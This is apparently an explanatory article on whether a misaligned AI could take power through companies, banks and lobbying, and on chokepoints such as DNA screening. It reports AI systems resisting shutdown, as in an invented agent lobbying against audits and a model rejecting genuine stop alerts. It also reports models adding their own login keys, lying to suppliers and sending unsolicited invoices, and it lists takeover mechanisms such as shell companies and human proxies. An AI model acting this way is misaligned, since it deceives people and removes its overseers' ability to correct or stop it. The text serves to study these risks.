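# Could a misaligned AI take power through human institutions, without weapons?

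## Misaligned AI, power and institutions: the background

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or several acting together, deliberately and lastingly removes people's ability to steer their own society. Many accounts involve weapons, such as an engineered pathogen or a fleet of armed drones. In another version, the AI uses no weapons and works through banks, companies, political parties and ministries, much as ambitious people do.

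Suppose a software firm runs an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself) and tells it to increase sales. The agent earns money from extra programming contracts and pays a formation service to register a company, which opens a bank account. The company hires an accountant, some salespeople and a public relations consultant, none of whom has ever met the director. Two years later, the company is paying for a campaign against a bill that would require audits of AI systems. Each step is lawful on its face, and a registrar or bank clerk who looked at any one of them would see ordinary business. Together, though, the steps serve a goal that nobody gave the agent. It is trying to keep itself running, and an audit might lead the firm to shut it down.

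The case is invented, but it shows what the main terms mean. The agent is a *misaligned AI*, an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment is different from incompetence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market, as intended, but misjudges a share price. A misaligned AI competently pursues the wrong goal, like an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

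*Power* is the ability to get the outcomes one wants, including against the wishes of others. An *institution* is a lasting set of rules and roles that people recognise, such as a company, a court, a bank or a ministry. Institutions matter here because their roles give power to whoever holds them. A finance director, for example, can move large sums without threatening anybody. *Capture* happens when an actor gains control of an institution's decisions and has aims that differ from the institution's purpose. The agent above has captured nothing so far, because it founded its own company. It would capture an audit office if the officials began deciding cases as its lobbyists wished.

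*Disempowerment* is people's lasting loss of the ability to steer their society or correct its course, and a *takeover* is disempowerment that AI systems deliberately cause. One defeated bill is neither, because the next parliament can pass it. Carlsmith sets the threshold at the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity. A *harm route* is the whole sequence of steps from an AI's first action to a catastrophic result. The invented case covers only the first steps of a harm route, since a lobbying campaign is still far from leaving a society unable to correct itself.

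### Misuse, takeover and gradual disempowerment

The same campaign against the audit bill could have other causes. If the firm's owner tells the agent to defeat the bill and hide who paid, a person is misusing AI to gain power. The agent is doing what its user wants, and investigators can look for a human culprit. If the agent arranges the campaign for its own goals, an AI is seeking power, and arresting the owner would not stop it.

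People can also lose power to AI without any person or AI planning it. Thousands of firms might each hand their lobbying, drafting and hiring to AI systems because the systems do the work more cheaply, until people can no longer take the decisions back. This process is called *gradual disempowerment*.

Real cases could blur these distinctions. An AI that seeks power may act through a *human proxy*, a person who acts for it knowingly or not, and from the outside this looks like ordinary misuse. A misaligned AI also has less to do to take power in a firm that has already delegated most of its decisions. Carlsmith treats cases where people knowingly choose to share power with AI systems separately, since the worry is about disempowerment that AI systems impose.

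### Why an AI might seek power

An agent trying to cure a disease, win at chess or sell shoes will generally do better with more money, computing capacity and allies, and it will achieve nothing once it is switched off. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, which researchers call *instrumental convergence*. This is the usual argument for why an AI might seek power, and it does not assume that the AI would enjoy having it. Its best-known proponents are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Carlsmith points to a rudimentary example, in which the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. Both teams learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps, because whoever controlled those tended to win.

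In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out and then attacks. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and V\*(*s*) is the total that the best possible plan would collect starting from *s*. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E takes the average over the reward functions the agent might have. A powerful state is therefore a good starting point, on average, for the goals an agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power. Of all the ways to reshuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the state with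 more options as the one with fewer. An agent that has shut down can only stay shut down, so most reshufflings favour staying on.

The main objection is that an agent can have a reason to seek power without being disposed to seek it. Thorstad notes that money would serve many of a person's goals, but most people still would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. A takeover requires an agent that will pursue power so far, and with so little concern for anything else, that it finds disempowering humanity acceptable.

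The theorem does not close that gap. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, it offers more options than the rest of the environment, so the same theorem favours entering it. Perhaps engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or perhaps a sensible agent would notice that all those states amount to being off, in which case counting options was always a poor guide to its behaviour.

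Thorstad also doubts that training will distort a capable model's goals badly enough. He reports asking GPT-4o, an older chatbot model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because what a model says in a chat may not match what it does in a long task.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument. Power is useful more often than not to an agent with randomly drawn goals, but it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, whether a seat on a bank's board gives an agent more power than control of a newspaper depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney finds the argument more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Institutional routes mostly begin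 with choices like the one between the bank and the newspaper, so the argument gives little guidance on whether an AI would start down one. It is more relevant to an AI that can already see how to complete such a route.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith conceded that he had earlier left instrumental convergence "too amorphous", and set out further conditions for an AI to seek power. The AI must make plans and stick to them. It must care about consequences far enough ahead for power to be useful. And it must judge going rogue to be better overall than its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates this last condition with an employee who could try to hack her company's payment system for $10 million. She has a 50% chance of success, and would have to live on the run if she succeeded. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, but also on how content she is with her job, how much she dislikes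 lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

Institutional routes change this calculation in both directions. When every step is lawful, a trained aversion to theft or violence is less of an obstacle to the AI, and a refused loan sets it back far less than a failed coup would. But companies and campaigns take years to produce results, so these routes are useful only to an AI that sticks to one plan for that long.

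Experiments are needed to establish whether real systems have the disposition. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that by late 2026 AI agents could plan, use software tools and act on outside systems, and were starting to work over longer periods and make significant decisions with less human oversight. The available tests of what such agents do with that freedom are narrow.

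In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux server and looked for actions that the task did not require, such as a model adding its own login key while configuring remote access. Across 2,800 tasks, and after correction against human judgements, the models' rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to 5.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, which the researchers attribute partly to confusion, as the model imagined instructions for tasks later in its queue and began work on them. The low rates are probably not due to the detector missing power-seeking, because it flagged every run in which the researchers explicitly told a model to grab privileges.

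However, on a separate measure, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the genuine security alerts that ordered it to abandon its task, because they looked like an impostor's. Azarm and colleagues did not count this as power-seeking, but the distinction may matter little to an operator trying to stop the system. All seven models tested predate the strongest models of late 2026, and none of the tasks involved running a business or a campaign.

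Huang and colleagues tested 13 models in 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when a model both completed a harmful objective and got past a monitor. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, yet Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. The team built a motive into every scenario, so the failure rates do not measure how often a model would seek power unprompted. The difference between the two models does show that capability alone does not determine how a model behaves, which supports Thorstad's distinction between reason and disposition. It gives no assurance that every model will lack the disposition.

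### How an AI could gain power

Lists of the ways an AI could take power go back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists its six strategic skills as intelligence amplification (an AI improving its own intelligence), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom calls a skill a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Making money is on the list, but as a way to fund a takeover that ends in open action, which might begin with killing humans.

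Carlsmith drew on Bostrom for a longer list of eleven mechanisms, but assumed less. The AI need not outperform people at everything, and several systems might compete. Carlsmith's examples make it possible to sort the mechanisms by whether they need physical force, though Carlsmith did not do so.

| Mechanism | What it covers | Force or institutions? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial resources | Investing, selling goods and services, stealing, influence over wealthy actors | Institutions are enough |
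| Human labour | Pay, promises, persuasion, blackmail, physical threats | Institutions are enough; threats are one option among several |
| Social influence | Lobbying, swaying public debate, regulatory capture, backing candidates or companies | Institutions are enough |
| Compute (processing capacity) | Renting, buying, hacking or manufacturing it | Money can buy it |
| Automated infrastructure | Factories, laboratories, vehicles, power grids, weapons systems | Money can buy or lease much of it; weapons systems bring in force |
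| Technology development | Better chips, manufacturing and weapons | Money can pay for laboratories and staff; force enters only with weapons |
| Capability enhancement | New or stronger skills, through compute, data and trial and error | No force; money helps |
| Secrecy | Hiding activity, shell companies, impersonating people | No force; partly institutional |
| Hacking | Breaking into computers to take money, information or control | Neither |
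| Coordination | Copies of an AI, or different AIs, sharing information and acting together | Neither |
| Destructive capacity | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, armed drones, attacks on food, water or energy | Physical force |

Only destructive capacity inherently requires force. An AI can gain money, labour and influence entirely through institutions, and money buys much of what the middle rows describe. The mechanisms can also reinforce one another. For example, an AI could use a company's profits to rent computing capacity, run more copies of itself, and have those copies take on more paid work.

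None of this makes success likely. Carlsmith calls any such list speculative and incomplete, and offered his partly to show how many constraints a power-seeking AI would face. Governments, companies and banks monitor their internal activity. How much money an AI could gain would depend on its starting position and its competitors, and its opponents might have capable AI systems of their own.

Carlsmith describes destruction and coercion as one salient way to disempower people, but adds that an AI's central route to power could instead "rely heavily on peaceful means", such as selling things people value. Such a route could still involve some force. An AI might need force only at the end, to stop people from taking back what it had gained, or it might never need force at all.

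## What a chokepoint is and why it helps against weapons misuse

Defenders care whether a harm route needs weapons, because weapons need physical ingredients and people can guard those. Anyone who wants a nuclear bomb, for example, has to obtain nuclear material. Guards who stop that step do not have to know the rest of the plan. A *chokepoint* is a step of this sort, and it has to meet four conditions:

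- Necessity: nearly every successful harm route passes through the step.
- Visibility: defenders can see someone attempting it.
- Refusal: defenders can turn that person away.
- Time: defenders can act before the harm happens.

The security gate at an airport meets all four conditions. Passengers must go through it to reach a plane, scanners show what is in their bags, staff can refuse to let them board, and all of this happens before take-off. Without any one of these conditions, the gate would be nearly useless. For instance, passengers could avoid it through an unlocked side door, and a scanner that took a day to produce its images would reveal a weapon only after the plane had left.

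### A chokepoint as a cut in a graph

We can define necessity mathematically with a *graph*, which is a set of points (nodes) connected by arrows. Each node is a step, and an arrow from one node to another means that someone who has completed the first step can go on to the second. A harm route is then a path along the arrows from a starting node S to a harm node H. A *cut* is a set of steps between S and H whose removal leaves no path from one to the other.

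Suppose that there are four steps between S and H, called A, B, C and D, and that the arrows allow exactly these paths:

- S → A → C → H
- S → A → C → D → H
- S → B → C → H
- S → B → C → D → H

Blocking A leaves the two paths through B, and blocking D leaves the two that go straight from C to H. Blocking C leaves no paths, so C is a cut by itself. Defenders can put every guard at C without knowing whether an attacker started with A or B.

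Now suppose somebody finds a way to go from B directly to D. The new path S → B → D → H avoids C, and no single step is a cut any longer. Defenders now have to block two steps, such as C and D, instead of one, even though the only change is one extra arrow.

Karl Menger proved the general rule in 1927. If no arrow runs directly from S to H, the smallest number of steps that defenders must block equals the largest number of paths that have no step in common. At first every path used C, so the number was one. With the new arrow, S → A → C → H and S → B → D → H have no step in common, so the number is two. A long list of routes is therefore manageable if the routes share a step. Guarding C would block even a thousand routes that all pass through it, whereas ten entirely separate routes would require ten guarded steps.

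Some routes bypass any real chokepoint, so the condition is "nearly every" route. If 90 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed go through C, and guards stop 80 per cent of those, they prevent 72 per cent of the harm. This assumes that attackers do not adapt, but an attacker who knows a way around C will take it.

### Nuclear material and ordered DNA

Nuclear material is close to an ideal chokepoint. Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large industrial plant. Governments own or license nearly all of the existing stock. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check declared material in most countries, exporters need licences to sell the specialised equipment, and a new plant takes years to build. Refusing access is the hardest condition to meet when the builder is a state. North Korea expelled the inspectors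 in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006, although other governments knew about the programme and had years to respond. The material is therefore a much better chokepoint against a small group than against a government.

Synthetic DNA is a less obvious candidate for a chokepoint. Biologists often order it online. They send a company the sequence they want, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. *Screening* means comparing the sequence with a list of dangerous ones, known as sequences of concern, and checking who is buying. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a June 2026 report from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" in biology at present, because almost every way to engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic relies on synthetic DNA or its chemical relative RNA.

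The supplier can see what is being ordered, because the customer has to state the sequence, and can refuse the order. In 2026 *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compared recent rules from governments, industry and standards bodies, and found they largely agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, when an order contains a sequence of concern, also verify that the customer and the intended use are legitimate. There is also time to act, because a supplier can hold an order until the customer answers its questions, and the buyer would still have a lot of laboratory work to do after delivery.

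### How far DNA screening has come

The conditions hold only if suppliers screen. The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's administration then made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but the replacement did not come out until 5 November 2026.

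The new policy will take full effect in October 2027. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening systems rather than rely on the suppliers' claims. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

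The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals. This gap matters because an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, a July 2026 paper. Trump's order had aimed to cover that research too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. It wants Congress to merge two pending bills into one law that covers every supplier. Life scientists, technologists and former White House officials had already called for mandatory screening in an open letter of June 2026, as GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports.

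The gap changes the graph because "order DNA" is a single node only if every supplier applies the same checks. Otherwise it splits into a guarded node and an open one, and an attacker needs only the open one. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grant-maker. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. That could leave up to a fifth of suppliers open, so they also want policies and disclosures that keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

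Specialists welcomed the November policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news story based on reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that people can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Her objection casts doubt on whether synthesis is a necessary step, and is hard to reconcile with IFP's "almost every". Settling the question would require a list of the routes and an estimate of how likely each is to succeed, which nobody could safely publish.

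Coverage abroad is uneven. The United Kingdom published guidance for all suppliers and users in October 2024, and an international standard for screening appeared the same year. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, a June 2026 paper, notes that countries need not adopt the standard and that some have no explicit screening rules. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that American rules might lead foreign suppliers to start screening to keep access to the American market.

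### Information and physical bottlenecks

AI developers' own defence against misuse is to train models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal withholds information, so its value depends on whether information is what the attacker lacks. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University and OpenAI, discusses this in a July 2026 essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. He writes that the main bottleneck in a cyberattack is information. Someone planning a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack also faces a physical bottleneck, because they must get materials, make the weapon and distribute it without anyone noticing. Barak observes that cyberattacks are common and attacks with these weapons are very rare.

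Rarity fits this explanation but does not prove it. Cyberattacks also make money, and few people may want to start an epidemic even if they could.

Barak considers biological weapons potentially the most "information-bottlenecked" of these weapons, since many would-be attackers could already get the materials and equipment. An AI that supplies the missing expertise would therefore help a biological attacker more than a nuclear one, who would still lack the material. It also follows that defenders still have to build part of the physical bottleneck in biology. Barak wants suppliers to screen more DNA orders, and recommends early detection of viruses, rapid vaccines and better protective equipment. Freely available models keep improving, so Barak expects refusals only to "buy time" for these defences.

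Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, notes that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory skills, and gives this as one reason to make screening mandatory. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026), a July post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a similar result, in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent on a virology test, putting it at the 100th percentile of the human experts who had taken it. The post also cites a randomised trial in a real laboratory, where AI assistance showed signs of helping with specific tasks but had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks. The trial suggests that knowing the answers was not enough, but it leaves open how much newer models could help the same people.

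### When safeguards on models leak

Refusals are also easy to remove or bypass. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and cut them off. If it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, anyone can run a copy in private and train the refusals away. Refusals can fail on hosted models too. Ben_N mentions that the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos over concerns about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

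Ben_N argues that physical chokepoints can still hold. If the dangerous step requires synthetic DNA, specialised equipment and controlled materials, governments can guard those whatever the attacker has learned from the model. The protection depends much less on how capable models become, how well their safeguards work, or whether their weights are public. In the six-node example, attackers with a leaky model have more ways to get from S to A or B, but C is still a cut. The argument would fail if they also learned a way around C from the model, like the arrow from B to D.

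Ben_N derives a "minimum-viable" policy from this. Governments would start with the physical steps, fund technical safeguards and give defenders early access to the strongest models. They would restrict public access to models only as a last resort, because broad restrictions concentrate power and make it harder for outsiders to see what AI companies have built. Published weights are the hardest case for this policy, and Ben_N accepts that they may need stricter limits because nobody can recall them.

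The post presents an argument but does not test it. Ben_N wrote it mainly to clarify the issue and describes the concerns as not particularly novel. The post's central claim is still hard to dispute where all four conditions hold, because better advice cannot replace a necessary material that an attacker lacks.

### Where physical chokepoints stop working

People who favour chokepoints acknowledge that chokepoints would fail in some conditions. Ben_N worries most about a path to catastrophe becoming "cheap, local, fast, and hard to detect". An attacker who can work locally doesn't need a supplier, so no supplier can notice the attempt or refuse to help.

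Biology has already moved some way in this direction. The materials for synthesising one virus's genome cost $300,000 in 2002, and IFP estimates that they cost less than $1,000 today. Benchtop synthesisers now let laboratories print DNA themselves. The November policy responds by requiring the machines themselves to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions. But as Gronvall points out in 王's story, the requirement applies only to newly sold machines, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or replace older ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns more generally that regulators lack the awareness and enforcement capacity to keep up as the technical barriers fall.

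A chokepoint can fail if the dangerous process is too fast, even when defenders see everything. If the process takes weeks and needs visible inputs, the authorities have time to intervene. Ben_N quotes a friend, Lee Wall, who describes the opposite extreme, in which a person could destroy the world by snapping their fingers and no amount of surveillance would help. A range of technologies between these extremes could be controlled only by very intrusive monitoring. Ben_N considers this very unlikely in near-term misuse scenarios but plausible later.

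Customer checks also do little to stop people who already have legitimate access. In a reply below the post, Ben_N says the most worrying actors may be state programmes, small teams with their own laboratories and compromised insiders. A supplier that checks such a customer may find a real laboratory with a credible reason to order.

Finally, defenders can only cut the routes they know about. Barak notes that standard game theory assumes both players know every available move, but a much more intelligent player may have moves its opponent has never thought of. Barak hopes that intelligence scales with computing power, so that defenders with more computing power than attackers can stay ahead. This is reasonable against a terrorist with a public model, since governments and AI companies can use the same model or a better one.

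### Why persuasion resists the method

In a footnote, Ben_N doubts that persuasion could be a catastrophic form of misuse, unless a superintelligence had something like mind control. Ben_N also says the idea seems "incredibly hard to turn into a coherent threat model", meaning an account of who could cause a harm, by which steps and with what resources.

One explanation for why nobody can write down a convincing sequence of steps is that no sequence would work and the danger is small. People are stubborn, they hear competing messages, and changing their opinions rarely gives anyone lasting control over them.

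The danger may also be real but the method may not suit it. Analysts can organise a threat model for a bioweapon around a scarce ingredient, but persuasion consists of ordinary speech. It can reach people through many separate paths, so by Menger's theorem the graph would have no small cut. Defenders would need to block many steps, however likely the harm was.

We would expect the difficulty Ben_N reports whether the danger is large or small, so it isn't evidence for either. Measurements of how far AI can change what people believe and do would be more direct evidence. The footnote is also a list, made "off the top of my head", of ways people might misuse AI. It does not consider an AI with its own goals that spends years hiring, lobbying and making friends, so it leaves open whether institutional checks, such as a bank's identity check, could meet the four conditions against such an AI.

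## Money: can an AI earn, hold and spend it?

An AI that tried to hire staff, lobby officials or win an audience would have to pay for most of it. Money matters more than other resources it might gather, such as social media followers or stolen passwords, because money can be exchanged for so many other things. With it, an AI can rent computing power, hire people, instruct lawyers and buy advertising, and the sellers need not share its goals or even know what they are.

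The price of computing is public. AI companies charge by the *token*, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Ignoring the cost of reading, $1,000 buys 25 million written tokens, about as much text as 200 novels.

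### Earning, holding and spending

To earn money online, an agent needs customers and usually a payment firm to process card payments. The firm can freeze the money or return it if customers complain. To hold money, the agent needs an account, and banks open accounts only for people and companies they have identified. The law does not treat an AI as a person, so the balance belongs to somebody else. To spend money, the agent needs a card or a way to make transfers, and sellers willing to deal with it.

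Digital currencies such as bitcoin make it easier for an AI to hold money. Whoever has the *private key*, a long secret number, controls the coins, and software can store that number. These currencies help less with earning and spending, since most shoppers, landlords and employees use ordinary money, and exchanges that convert between the two generally have to identify their customers. The companies that issue some dollar-linked coins can also freeze them.

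Nearly all the evidence is about earning. In the main real-money experiments, the researchers supplied the bank accounts and cards, so neither a profit nor a loss would show whether an AI could get an account by itself.

### Simulated businesses

The best-known test of earning is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of businesses to see what they do. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, with no human help. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the season, the weather and the price. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model must pay $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

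OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the Vending-Bench 2 benchmark with an average final balance of $15,515, and the best score has risen by about $822 a month. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's balance.

These balances don't include the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports separately. A simulated year cost $810 to run with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, whose balance averaged $14,428. Either model's balance would have covered its running cost many times over.

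Models might do worse running real shops. All three in that round lied to suppliers, for instance by inventing rival quotes, and a real supplier who found out could stop trading with them. High scores do not require lying, though, since Andon Labs never saw GPT-6 Astra lie.

Models may also recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. It remembered the benchmark's paper and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. Its score may therefore understate what it could do with a real vending machine.

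An earlier Fable model did extremely well at a different simulated business, so success in one is evidently a poor guide to success in another. In CEO-Bench, which Princeton University released in June 2026, a model gets $1 million and 500 simulated days to run a start-up. It has to use subscriptions, complaints and social media to infer what 26 groups of customers want and can afford. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026) reports that most models ended with less than $1 million, while Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $47.1 million and cost $386 in computing.

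### Project Vend and the AI Village

In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for about a month. The model chose products, set prices and answered customers, while Andon's staff did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes the loss to mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model also promised refunds it never processed and told customers it would meet them in a blue blazer and red tie.

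Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an expansion to seven machines, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales (not profit). People still did the ordering and restocking, for a fee.

The second phase brought in a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and extra AI roles, including a chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Business improved, but IntuitionLabs points out that all these changes happened at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each one helped.

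A similar pair of agents did badly running a shop at the *Wall Street Journal*. They started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up in what Futurism calls financial ruin. The journalists had set out to talk the shopkeeper into giving away its stock, so the test was harsher than what an ordinary shop would face. It is a fairer test for an AI with a lot of money, because people would try to take that money.

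By June 2026, Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, had told a *Fortune* conference that "I don't actually think humans can do much better" than the original vending machine (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson has an interest in this claim and gave no accounts to support it. He also said that performance drops as a business gets more complicated. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager and human staff, was losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

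In spring 2025, the group Sage began a public experiment called the AI Village. It gave four AI agents a computer each and a shared chat, and asked them to choose a charity and raise money for it. They raised about $2,000 in a month. In a later task, agents competed to sell merchandise from online shops and made small sums. It is hard to tell how much the agents achieved without human help, because members of the public watched them and could send them advice. Many donors presumably gave because they liked the experiment, and an AI hiding its purpose could not count on that.

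### Starting a business from nothing

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026) is a harder test because the models had to think of a business and sell to strangers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, and all fifteen lost money.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, card processing, web hosting and email. The models could not send unsolicited messages and had to deliver within 24 hours. Andon's rules allowed no human help, but GPT-6.2 Astra asked for it 21 times, and Gemini completed tasks that the other two models passed to a person. Some obstacles were legal formalities. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a form.

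Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, worth $698, mostly from same-day funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. It spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost only $89 per business. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

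Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, got similar results with less supervision. In its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. No customer paid them anything. Two of them sent strangers unsolicited invoices totaling $12,431, which the researchers voided. In the company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model took over a working phone app for a day and gained five users, but still lost $447.

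These trials lasted only three days, and many human founders earn nothing in their first three days. The trials show that current models cannot quickly turn a small stake into an income, but they are much weaker evidence of what an AI could earn if it could wait a year for customers to find it.

### What an agent must earn to keep running

An agent that nobody supports has to cover its business costs and its own computing. The Bottleneck experiment gives an idea of how much computing an agent uses. The seven agents read 274 million tokens and wrote 7.2 million, or about 39.1 million and 1.03 million each. At Fable 5.2's prices, that comes to

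39.1 × $8 + 1.03 × $40 ≈ $354

for three days, or $118 a day. Over a year it would be about $43,000. This is probably on the high side, because AI companies often charge less for text that a model reads repeatedly.

Andon did not publish the computing costs of its fifteen businesses. If Fable's five used computing at the same rate, their average accounts for the 77 hours would look like this:

| Per business | Amount |
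|---|---|
| Sales | $140 |
| Advertising and other business costs | −$342 |
| Computing (estimate) | −$379 |
| Result | −$581 |

Sales would have had to be about five times higher to cover the spending. At this rate of loss, the $1,000 stake would last five and a half days.

Turning more clicks into sales would close part of the gap. Fable turned 1.7 per cent of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people, as Faisal notes. At 4 per cent, the same clicks would have brought in about $328, which would nearly cover the business costs but leave nothing for computing.

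Using less computing would help more. GPT-6 Sol's computing cost 28 cents a day over its simulated year, because running a vending machine takes few decisions. The break-even point can therefore range from less than a dollar to more than $100 a day, depending on how much computing the business needs. An agent with a larger plan would also have to pay for the computing it used to make that plan.

An agent that buys tokens depends on an AI company that can close its account. A model that had copied its own weights to an outside server would avoid this, but it would have to rent chips and pay for them even when they were idle. If it needed eight chips at $2 an hour each, it would pay $384 a day, or about $140,000 a year.

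Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers this case for Claude Opus 4.6. It finds a substantial risk that an escaped copy would stop running because it ran out of money or hit a technical problem. Yet it rates the model's poor ability to fund itself as only a weak mitigating factor. It puts more weight on Anthropic's monitoring, the lack of any sign that the model wanted to escape, and the limited harm an escaped copy could do. The low rating seems right, because the report allows that a model might steal computing power instead of paying for it, and models are quickly getting better at earning money. Opus 4.6 averages about $8,000 on Vending-Bench 2, roughly half of GPT-6 Astra's score.

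An escaped model could also sell its labour, but the quality of its work is still a problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. On *StartupBench*, a set of tasks based on services that people already pay for, the strongest model completed about 30 per cent of them.

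Price competition may be the more lasting problem. Anyone can rent the same model, so a customer has little reason to pay an independent agent much more than the cost of the tokens. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) observes that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2. A model better than anything on sale, such as one that escaped before its release, would face less of this competition.

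### From income to power

Even if an AI makes a profit, the sums in these experiments would pay for only a few advertisements, and political influence costs far more. A larger income would give more people a reason to investigate. Tax authorities want to know who owns a profitable business, and can seize its assets if nobody pays the tax. Creditors can sue, and a court can order a bank to hand over the balance. Rivals copy whatever sells and complain to regulators about competitors they suspect of cheating. The AI would need a human proxy to answer most of these challenges.

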